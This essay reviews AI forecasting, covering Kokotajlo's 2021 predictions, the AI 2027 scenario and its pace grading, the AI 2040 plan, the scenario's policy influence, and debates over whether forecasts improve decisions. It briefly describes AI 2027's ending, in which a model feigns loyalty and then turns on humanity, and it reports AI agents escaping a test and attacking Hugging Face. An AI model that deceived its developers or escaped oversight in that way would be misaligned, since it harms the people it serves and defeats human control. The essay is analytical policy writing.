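Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He made his best guess about the next year, assumed it was right, made his best guess about the year after, and so on to 2026. Collier (2026) went through the claims with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and found them "frighteningly accurate".

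| Forecast made in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Chatbots write "notes to self" to reach better answers, then work in teams | Right, and roughly on time |
| By 2023, AI revenue can pay for training runs that cost over $100 million | Right |
| The US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | Happened in late 2022 |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots in 2026 | Too low |
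| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | Wrong: it got worse |
| AI propaganda surges | Apparently much smaller than he feared |
| Political camps move to separate versions of the internet by 2026 | Wrong |

The technical claims were mostly right and the political and cultural ones mostly wrong, as Nardo (2026) also concluded in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Kokotajlo told Collier how he may have gone wrong about the internet. In 2021 he thought technology companies were using their moderation rules to favour the left. He expected them to do the same with AI, and conservatives to build their own systems in response. Extrapolation had worked for computing power, but it failed for company politics because many companies stopped favouring the left and some came to support Donald Trump.

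OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he published the 2021 story, and forecasting AI was part of his job. The hire is the clearest decision that followed from the story, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for it. Hardly any of the story could be checked by then, so OpenAI was presumably more impressed by his reasoning than by his record. The public had to wait longer for the sequel he had promised about 2027 and beyond. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that he could not speculate freely in public while he worked at OpenAI, and the sequel appeared only after he left in 2024.

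### The story and its two endings

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and is far beyond it by early 2028. China steals the leading American model and stays close behind, which gives both governments a reason to neglect safety.

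The story splits into two endings in late 2027, when OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using a model that may be working against it. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using the model, which pretends to be loyal until machines can run the economy without people, perhaps as early as 2030, and then turns on humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, as eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describes, developers constrain their systems so that people can still understand them. Humanity survives, but fewer than a hundred technology magnates and American officials hold most of the power.

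Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the other ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They said they aimed for accuracy and were not recommending the scenario.

### The most likely year and the median

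The title misled many people about what the authors believed. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians (the years by which they gave it a 50% chance) were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and his co-authors' ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s.

The most likely year and the median can easily differ. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 25% in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 45% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028, when the running total first passes 50%. An official deciding what to have ready by the end of 2027 needs a third figure, the chance that AGI arrives by then, which is 35% here.

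Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested on the day of publication that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast. He also admitted that the team had kept the year 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. The authors added a note about their median forecasts to the top of *AI 2027* in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. By then, many people knew only its title.

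### How the authors graded the pace

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit Kokotajlo had founded, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The multiplier behind this figure compares the time reality took to make some amount of progress with the time the scenario took:

pace = time taken in the scenario / time taken in reality

OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out and had reached $500 billion by October 2025, about six months later. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, after about two months. By this rough measure, the actual pace was about one third of the scenario's.

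In the scenario, AI takes over all programming at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives at about the end of that year, after 33 months. With the overall multiplier of 65%, these events would take 32 and 51 months, which moves them to late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected somewhat later dates, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

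In July they raised the estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. The same calculation, without the adjustment for slower growth, would put the two events around August 2027 and December 2028.

The change from 65% to 75% is less meaningful than it looks, because the February figure depended heavily on the averaging method. The authors got 65% by grouping the predictions into categories and averaging the categories. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, the same as the figure five months later, and the median was 84%. The authors thought both of these were worse measures.

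Some individual grades also depended on what the authors compared reality with. For example, the length of programming tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of a curve they had published, which contained an error. Most other results were less ambiguous. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software fixes, were well behind the prediction, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

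The scenario shares one weakness with the 2021 story. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected China to bring its AI laboratories and computing power under central control by mid-2026. Nardo notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

### The estimate of November 2026

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up its own development sooner than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Their main evidence was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would not be surprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

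From this they calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The figure is consistent with multiplying speed-ups, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. The same method would turn METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into roughly 1.2 to 2.4. In the scenario, AI reaches a 1.7-fold speed-up only about five months later, in spring 2027.

The July figure, 75% of the predicted pace, covers how far many public measures had moved since April 2025, including test scores, company valuations and computing power. The November figure, five months ahead, is an estimate of how much AI was helping one company's research at one moment. That help could be ahead of schedule while overall progress since April was still behind, so the two figures don't mean that AI as a whole had moved ahead of the prediction.

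The November figure matters more for what happens next, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. It is also less certain than the other figure, since it relies on a wide estimate and a guess about causes. In February, the authors had graded AI's contribution to research as behind the scenario, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

Less than three months before the November post, the chance of this much acceleration by that month was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model. If METR is right, the forecast gets a Brier score above 0.92. It would then have underestimated the speed of progress, whereas Kokotajlo's critics usually accuse him of overestimating it.

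His published estimates have moved in both directions:

| When | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024, on starting *AI 2027* | Median of 2027 |
| April 2025, on publishing it | Median of 2028 |
| Late 2025 | Median of 2030 |
| August 2026 | Median of about 2028 |
| September 2026 | 50% chance by the end of 2028 that companies automate AI research |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027 |

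The milestones differ slightly, so the moves are only roughly comparable. The November estimate assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Simple extrapolations in the same post gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and the authors' full model, adjusted to fit METR's figure, gave February 2027. The authors published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

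### What changed after the vice president read it

About a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, and video versions have had millions of views. Vice President JD Vance, the most powerful known reader, said on a New York Times podcast that he had read the paper. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo on the same podcast that May, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*.

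Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." His answer shows he understood the question, but he made no commitment.

No White House decision can be traced to his reading of *AI 2027*. Trump had ended the federal requirements for AI safety testing in January 2025, before the scenario came out, and the administration kept favouring fast development for about a year afterwards. The government changed its position in spring 2026, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Claude Mythos Preview. Officials thought its hacking ability was a national-security risk and opposed Anthropic's plan to offer the model to more companies.

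*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) gives a similar account. Large companies that had tried the model warned that it could undermine critical infrastructure, and officials then showed interest in restricting AI. Silicon Valley figures pushed back in early June. Warnings from companies that had tried a working system therefore seem to have had much more influence than a story about a future one.

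*AI 2027* may still have helped officials understand the significance of Mythos sooner. In Weiss's terms, this would be conceptual use. The scenario predicted that AI would become good at hacking as a by-product of learning to program, though not until early 2027. Memos from April 2026 that mention the scenario would be evidence of such use, as would a 2025 request from Vance's office for a briefing on losing control of AI. Without such documents, we can say at most that Vance knew about the danger earlier than he might have.

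### The reaction when the date moved

In late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast to 2030. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote that the United States had been building its policy and economy "around a fantasy". He had called the scenario a work of fiction when it appeared, and thought it helped companies such as OpenAI raise money by making AGI seem imminent. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled.

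The charge that the authors misled people is partly fair. They chose the title, kept it after Kokotajlo's median had moved, and benefited from the attention it got. But anyone who read Alexander's announcement knew from the first day that 2027 was not the authors' median. The change Marcus reported moved the median from 2028 to 2030, which is much less dramatic than canceling a firm prediction.

Marcus's larger claim, that national policy rested on the scenario, is hard to believe. Companies were already spending heavily on data centres before *AI 2027* was published in April 2025. A government following the scenario would have worried about losing control of AI, but the administration did very little about that in 2025. Krishnan's anger is better evidence that the scenario had reached the White House, but Marcus names no decision that Krishnan or anyone else based on it.

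Marcus also wrote that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Nobody can grade that prediction yet, but the evidence of November 2026 has made it look much less likely to hold. An official who stopped preparing because of the news in late 2025 would have lost a year of preparation just before the estimates moved earlier again. That official might also have trusted Kokotajlo less when he raised the alarm again, which is a drawback of putting 2027 in the title.

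### A case for racing or a case for pausing

Some readers thought *AI 2027* would encourage the race it warned about. One critic argued in an online discussion that most people took it as a warning about China rather than about unsafe AI, citing Vance's answer as proof. The plot partly supports this reading. China steals the American model, and even in the slowdown ending the president closes the AI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. A reader could easily conclude that the United States needs a single national champion.

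Another participant replied that Vance's answer was a success, because Washington had treated new technologies as contests with China for over a decade and it was remarkable that a vice president did not immediately reject a pause. This is the better reading. But his answer doesn't show that the scenario made him more willing to pause, since Douthat raised the idea and nobody knows what Vance would have said a month earlier.

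Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, has made the more serious version of the complaint. He thinks Kokotajlo's work reinforces the idea of a race with China, when it should deny that anyone can win a race to build something nobody can control. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said Ngo might be right, and explained that his team wrote about a race because policymakers already saw AI as one.

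Officials who already wanted to beat China could read the scenario as a reason to hurry, much as OpenAI's founders did with Bostrom's work. Officials who had never considered losing control of AI could learn from it that winning the race might not help. Surveying officials before and after they read it, or giving half of them a version without China, would show which effect is larger.

### AI 2040

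In July 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, about what governments should do. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if development continued as fast as possible, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

The plan depends on each country being able to catch the other cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) sets out the main steps:

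1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The authors estimate that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips into data centres that inspectors from both countries can monitor.
4. They raise the permitted level of AI together, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to control stronger ones.

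Companies would have to publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations would stay private. The delay is limited to about ten years because treaties tend to collapse, chips keep improving, and a country could use the missing 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous system in secret. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy would still roughly double every year.

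The plan could make matters worse if the agreement failed after several years of building data centres. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it nearly ten times as fast. A new race would then be much faster than the one the agreement had stopped. His team proposes giving both governments switches that can destroy the new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could put its data centres in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada, where the other country could easily seize them.

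Politics is again the least convincing part. A reader of the announcement objected that AI 2027 assumes politicians will come to see AI as its authors do, and never considers that a government might take over the AI companies. Kokotajlo himself regrets that nothing important happens in the story until there is a deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation at home would probably come first and make a deal easier.

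In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo put the chance that governments would adopt something like this plan at 18%, up from 15%, and the chance of an all-out race at 20%, down from 30%. Two events had encouraged him. In July, AI agents at OpenAI had escaped from a test and attacked the software company Hugging Face. About 1,000 AI company employees had then signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow development. Both events came after *AI 2040* but could have happened without it.

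Only one spending decision has a clear link to the plan. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, had recently recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology the plan requires. He may have learned what was missing by working on the plan, but the grants are not evidence that it persuaded anyone else.

The team has also gained access to decision-makers. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, delivered on 30 September, Kokotajlo (2026) asked a Senate subcommittee for much more openness from AI companies. He also asked the government to redirect computing power away from AI research, which by recent estimates uses about half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity. He suggested 10% as an example. Neither request had become federal law by early December.

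Kokotajlo and Alexander did not expect quick results from *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Alexander argued that governments adopt big changes during crises and use whatever plan is ready. If so, *AI 2040* is a precaution whose value nobody can judge until there is a crisis. Writing it took a small organisation about a year.

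### What an official could have used in April 2025

An official who thought 2027 was far too early could still have used the scenario to decide what to watch. In the story, the danger grows when AI starts speeding up AI research inside the companies, where the public can't see it. A government could have required the leading companies to report every quarter how much AI was speeding up their research. Instead, when the acceleration came, outsiders had to rely on METR's estimate and on figures that Anthropic chose to publish.

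As an invented example, suppose a government will lose $10 billion if AI research becomes automatic by the end of 2027 and it has made no preparations. It has two options:

- a reporting rule that costs $20 million and would prevent a tenth of the loss, which is worth having if the chance is above 2%
- an emergency programme to secure data centres that costs $2.5 billion and would prevent all of it, which is worth having above 25%

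An official who put the chance at 35% in April 2025 should have chosen the emergency programme, because it prevents much more of the loss. If the official lowered that estimate to 15% when timelines lengthened that autumn, only the reporting rule would still have been justified. A sceptic who had put the chance at 5% throughout should also have supported the reporting rule.

Reports would also have let the government tie expensive measures to events instead of dates. It could have decided in 2025 that inspectors would enter the laboratories and talks with China would begin once AI made research 1.5 times as fast. This plan would work equally well whether AI reached that threshold in 2026 or 2035. Lifland and colleagues considered an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November, so quarterly reports would probably have shown the change as it happened.

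The scenario's account of politics was less reliable, but an official could have used it in an exercise. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, recommended *AI 2027* because such stories can help people "notice important questions". One such question is who in the government would decide whether to stop a company's best model, and on what evidence. Senior officials could have answered it with a few days' work, without believing in any particular year.

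Kokotajlo's own example of such an exercise shows how people can dismiss a useful result. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed their attack, and the player commanding the American side placed a fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The officers disregarded this because they believed the Americans didn't know about the attack, but the Americans did know and had a fleet waiting.

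## Why accuracy still has to count

Accuracy still has to count, even though an official could have used *AI 2027* without believing its date. One reason is that a prediction's usefulness depends on its readers as well as its author. Drew McDermott's 1984 warning of an AI winter helped almost nobody, largely because of who heard it, and it would be unfair to mark him down for that. A more serious problem is how forecasters would behave if they knew they were graded only on usefulness.

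### An incentive to exaggerate

The company in the earlier example can spend $1 million to prevent a $20 million attack, and should do so if the chance of an attack is above 5%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 2% but wants the company to buy the fix anyway can get it to do so by saying 6%.

The Brier score discourages this lie, but only slightly. Someone who believes q and reports p expects to score (p − q)² worse than by being honest, which here is (0.06 − 0.02)² = 0.0016. The penalty is small because the score averages over all decision thresholds, and only people with thresholds between 2% and 6% would act differently. A common standard for ruling out luck is a lead of two standard errors. An honest forecaster could expect that lead over an exaggerating one only after about 200 separate events that each had a 2% chance, and nobody has that many resolved predictions of AI disasters.

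Grading forecasts on whether they prompt action would make things much worse, because it would reward the 6% forecast and give the honest 2% forecast nothing. But prompting action is different from improving a decision. If the chance really is 2%, the company loses $0.4 million on average by doing nothing, and the exaggerated forecast has led it to spend $1 million instead. That makes the decision $0.6 million worse, so the forecast's decision usefulness is negative.

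That answers the objection in principle, but the grader still needs an independent estimate of the true chance. If the grader knows only that the company bought the fix, they can't tell a forecaster who lied from one who believed the chance was 6%. Judging usefulness requires probabilities, and a record of accuracy is one of the best reasons to trust somebody's probabilities.

The best excuse for exaggerating is that decision-makers often ignore harm to other people. Suppose the attack would also do $80 million of damage to the company's customers. Counting everyone's losses, the threshold for acting is 1%, so a 2% risk is worth removing, and saying 6% would lead to a better outcome than saying 2%. But a regulator who had already counted the customers' losses might hear the 6% forecast too, and would then be willing to impose precautions costing up to $6 million when only $2 million was justified.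 The forecaster could instead have told the company about its customers' losses and still given the risk as 2%.

Exaggeration also stops working once people expect it. If readers learn to divide every warning by three, they will treat an honest estimate of 6% as 2%, and the company will turn down a fix it should have bought. This is a danger for AI risk predictions because many people who publish a probability of catastrophe also want governments or companies to act.

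### What false alarms do to later warnings

People who exaggerate will raise more false alarms, and their listeners may stop responding. Much of the evidence on this comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which were false alarms in one five-year period. That can still be a sensible rate, because taking shelter is a minor inconvenience and a tornado can kill.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false alarm rates. It found strong statistical evidence that tornadoes did more harm where the rate was higher. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, for *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that a tornado is more likely to kill people in an area where the rate is above average. He therefore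 saw merit in American forecasters setting a higher threshold for issuing a warning. This reduced false alarms, but forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave residents less time to take cover.

Other researchers have found a weaker effect or none. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, studied residents of the southeastern United States. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether that person took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their guesses about the share of false alarms did not correlate with the real figure. People are unlikely to lose trust in warnings because of false alarms they haven't noticed. Surprisingly, residents who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

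These results are hard to reconcile. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, which matter more than what people tell researchers, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that a statistical model misses. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) called the research on how accuracy affects the public's response "incomplete and inconclusive". They also examined tornadoes that arrive without a warning, which could damage trust too. The UCL Warning Research Centre was more worried in *False alarms and near misses* (2023), writing that warnings of hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time. Repeated false alarms probably do some harm, but these studies give little support to the popular belief that a single one destroys trust.

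How a forecaster words a warning may matter as much. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes work by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington, who found that people were more likely to trust and follow a warning that included a probability. One likely reason is that a plain alarm looks wrong if nothing happens, while a forecaster who gives a 10% chance has already said that the event probably won't happen.

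### From tornadoes to AI

The tornado research applies only partly to rare AI risks. Residents hear tornado warnings repeatedly from one agency and find out within hours whether a tornado came. Warnings of AI catastrophe come from many people, often with no date, and most of them could still come true, so officials have had much less chance to grow tired of false alarms.

In other respects, AI warnings lose credibility more easily. People in Oklahoma know tornadoes exist, but an official who has never seen an AI catastrophe may take a missed date as proof that the danger was imaginary. People may also hold one forecaster's mistake against another, as when critics of Anthropic's 2026 warning brought up OpenAI's GPT-2. One critic expects *AI 2027* to make AI safety researchers in general look like the boy who cried wolf.

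The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on how much is at stake in the next warning. Suppose each false alarm makes the software company ten percentage points less likely to listen to the forecaster's next warning. If listening next time would be worth $1 million, a false alarm costs $100,000 in lost trust. The forecaster should then urge the company to buy the fix only if the chance of an attack is above about 5.5%, instead of 5%. If listening would be worth $50 million, a false alarm costs $5 million and the threshold rises to 24%.

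Anyone who expects AI to become more dangerous is in the second position and has good reason not to demand drastic action on weak evidence. A forecaster can still report a 10% risk honestly and recommend only the precautions modest enough to be worth taking at that level of risk.

### The dispute over forecasting grants

Exaggeration and false alarms matter only if somebody acts on forecasts, and in April 2026 forecasters began arguing in public about whether anybody does. One critic, Abramovitch (2026), had once been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, he wrote that donors in the effective altruism movement had put nearly $100 million into forecasting and that this had led to hardly any demonstrably better decisions.

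Abramovitch compared forecasting with other causes the movement supports. Animal campaigners can point to hundreds of millions of cage-free hens, and a malaria charity to about 200,000 lives saved. He accepted that donors may reasonably fund a few projects that are unlikely to succeed, but thought they should stop funding the ones that don't produce results. In his view, forecasting kept its funding because it was fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

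Abramovitch's total is approximate. He added it up from a funder's spreadsheets, and the Swift Centre, which he said had received millions, replied that it hadn't and that most of its income came from clients. But another participant put one fund's forecasting grants at $15.9 million in 2025 alone, so the total is plausible. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, closed that fund on 30 March, nearly a month before Abramovitch's post, but still makes some forecasting grants through its other funds. Abramovitch entered his post for an essay prize, and the organiser disagreed with him, writing that he was "beating a dead horse" in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*.

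A participant in an earlier discussion, *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting*, had already made this complaint, calling the platforms that the foundation supported "underwhelming on publicly observable impact per dollar". The participant allowed that private influence might make up for this, but was sceptical.

In a reply to Abramovitch, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' decisions about safeguards, advised senior American national-security officials and helped government researchers in the United States and Britain, but that it could not publish many of the details. His public examples included the call for better AI benchmarks, research that Coefficient Giving had commissioned to guide its grants, and citations in the *International AI Safety Report*. He thought it fairer to compare the institute with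 think tanks, whose influence is also hard to measure. He conceded that forecasting research had fallen far short of his hopes, and that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress.

Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the private evidence. He also wanted the institute to estimate how much each changed decision was worth and how much its work had raised the chance of that change. Another critic doubted that AI companies would have behaved differently without the institute. If the institute had influenced them, this critic thought, the effect might have been harmful, because superforecasters tend to consider extinction from AI very unlikely. The institute answered that its work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree.

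The criticism about direction is the most important, and the institute's answer to it is incomplete. Two groups can agree and both be wrong. Before the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, virologists and superforecasters both overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI's help. A company that relied on either group could have bought more protection than the risk from models at the time justified. To find out whether confidential advice helped or harmed, someone has to check whether the forecasts behind it were accurate.

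### Accurate forecasts that nobody used

Some people who sell forecasting services agree with Abramovitch that forecasting has changed few decisions, but they don't think accuracy is the main obstacle. Newport, who now directs the Swift Centre, led the British Treasury team handling the economic response to the war in Ukraine. He draws on that experience in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* (2026), where he says senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so forecasters give them precise answers to questions they never asked. A minister's staff would probably send back a bare percentage as too technical.

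Newport thinks nobody in government cares whether one forecaster is two percentage points better than another. He sees the real benefit when two people in the same room discover that their forecasts are 40 points apart and have to explain why. He also says that Britain has closed its internal forecasting market, that American intelligence has ended its own, and that even organisations in the effective altruism movement struggle to use forecasts in their decisions.

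Another veteran of the business, whose companies have worked with more than 150 organisations, says clients left because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, never because the forecasts weren't accurate enough. Managers welcomed forecasts that supported their plans and disregarded accurate ones about delays, budget overruns and falling demand.

Both men have an interest in this explanation, because it puts the fault with the customers rather than the forecasts. It is still believable, and it fits Weiss's view that officials seldom act directly on research. But it shows only that accuracy isn't enough. Newport himself accepts that a forecast can't be "wildly wrong", and AI forecasts sometimes have been, including the superforecasters' forecast for the mathematical olympiad. An error that large could put a forecast on the wrong side of many decision thresholds.

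### What the public evidence supports

Abramovitch is right that the public evidence does not show decisions improving anywhere near enough to match the spending. Even in the best-documented case, the call for benchmarks, the forecasts may not have been decisive. Citations show that people noticed the forecasts, but people can cite a forecast without changing their plans.

The money may still have achieved something. Confidential advice leaves the same public record whether it was excellent or worthless, and a single decision can be worth a lot. In the earlier example of biological safeguards, a government spent $200 million a year to save at least 400 lives, which it valued at $400 million. A forecast that raised the chance of that decision by five percentage points would be worth at least $10 million a year. A forecast that lowered the chance by the same amount would do as much damage,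 and outsiders could not tell which had happened.

Outsiders can, however, check accuracy by comparing the institute's published forecasts with what happened. They don't need to see confidential documents or trust someone whose salary depends on how the forecasts are judged. A funder that stopped asking about accuracy would have to rely largely on testimony from forecasters and their clients.

### Writing the decision down first

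An organisation could settle much of this by recording its plans before it sees a forecast. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) contrasts buying a share, which is already a decision to back a company, with prediction markets, which "struggle to be connected to real world decisions". Anyone who commissions a forecast can make that connection by stating which decision the forecast is for.

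The company that was considering an auditor's report on its software could have kept a record like this:

| When | What to record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | The decision | Whether to buy a $3 million fix by June |
| Before the report | The threshold | Buy if the chance of an attack is above 15% |
| Before the report | The plan without a report | Don't buy, because the company puts the chance at 10% |
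| On receiving it | The forecast | 40% |
| In June | What the company did, and why | Bought the fix because of the report |
| A year later | What happened | Whether anyone attempted the attack |

A grader could see from this that the report changed the decision. If 40% was the right probability, the change was worth $5 million on average. The grader could also see that a report of 12% would have made no difference. Because the company chose its threshold in advance, nobody could move it afterwards to make the decision look better.

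When people record a forecast, the detail they most often leave out is what they would have done without it. Karnofsky is a rare exception. In 2016 he wrote one sentence on what he would have done if he had thought transformative AI less likely. Without that sentence, people arguing about Open Philanthropy's timelines would have had only later recollections to rely on.

Some organisations already do part of this. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers often write down probabilities for the outcomes of their grants to test and improve their judgment. GiveWell, which recommends charities, publishes forecasts linked to particular grants and invites outsiders to make their own. One forecast is about whether water-treatment devices will serve at least 5.8 million people in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh by the end of a programme's fourth year. GiveWell's researchers also judged forecasters' comments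 without seeing who wrote them, and awarded $3,500 in prizes.

*Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell series* reports that the most useful comments supplied new evidence or criticised GiveWell's approach and the figures in its models. One forecaster pointed out that boiling water and the time of year might affect measurements of chlorine, a possibility GiveWell had not thought much about. Another listed ways in which a study of eyeglasses could be biased. This supports Newport's view that reasoning can be worth more to a decision-maker than a number. But GiveWell did not name any grant that changed as a result. It could find out whether forecasts affect its grants by recording the chance of success below which it would refuse each one.

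Usefulness is easiest to check when a rule links the forecast to the decision. A researcher connected with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of experimental results, gave an example in the discussion of Abramovitch's post. Researchers can use a forecast of how large an effect will be to decide how many participants to recruit. By the standard formula, halving the expected effect quadruples the number needed, so anyone can work out how a forecast changed the decision and what the consequences of using a different one would have been. The same researcher is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. Such a trial could, for example, show forecasts to half of a group of officials and compare their choices with the other half's.

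A company could keep its records confidential by giving them to an outside reviewer, who would publish only how many decisions the forecasts had informed and how many they had changed. The Forecasting Research Institute already describes confidential cases to its funders, and those funders could publish the same counts. Persuading officials to write down a threshold would probably be harder, since critics could use it against anyone who ignored it. These records would also leave out any conceptual use of a prediction.

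Even a complete record of how the company used the auditor's forecasts would not show that the 40% estimate was right. Suppose the company checks its records after several years and finds that attackers struck after only one in ten of the reports that gave a 40% chance. Each $3 million fix would then have prevented an average of $2 million in losses. The auditor's reports changed the company's decision every time, at an average net loss of $1 million, and the company would never have known without checking the forecasts for accuracy.
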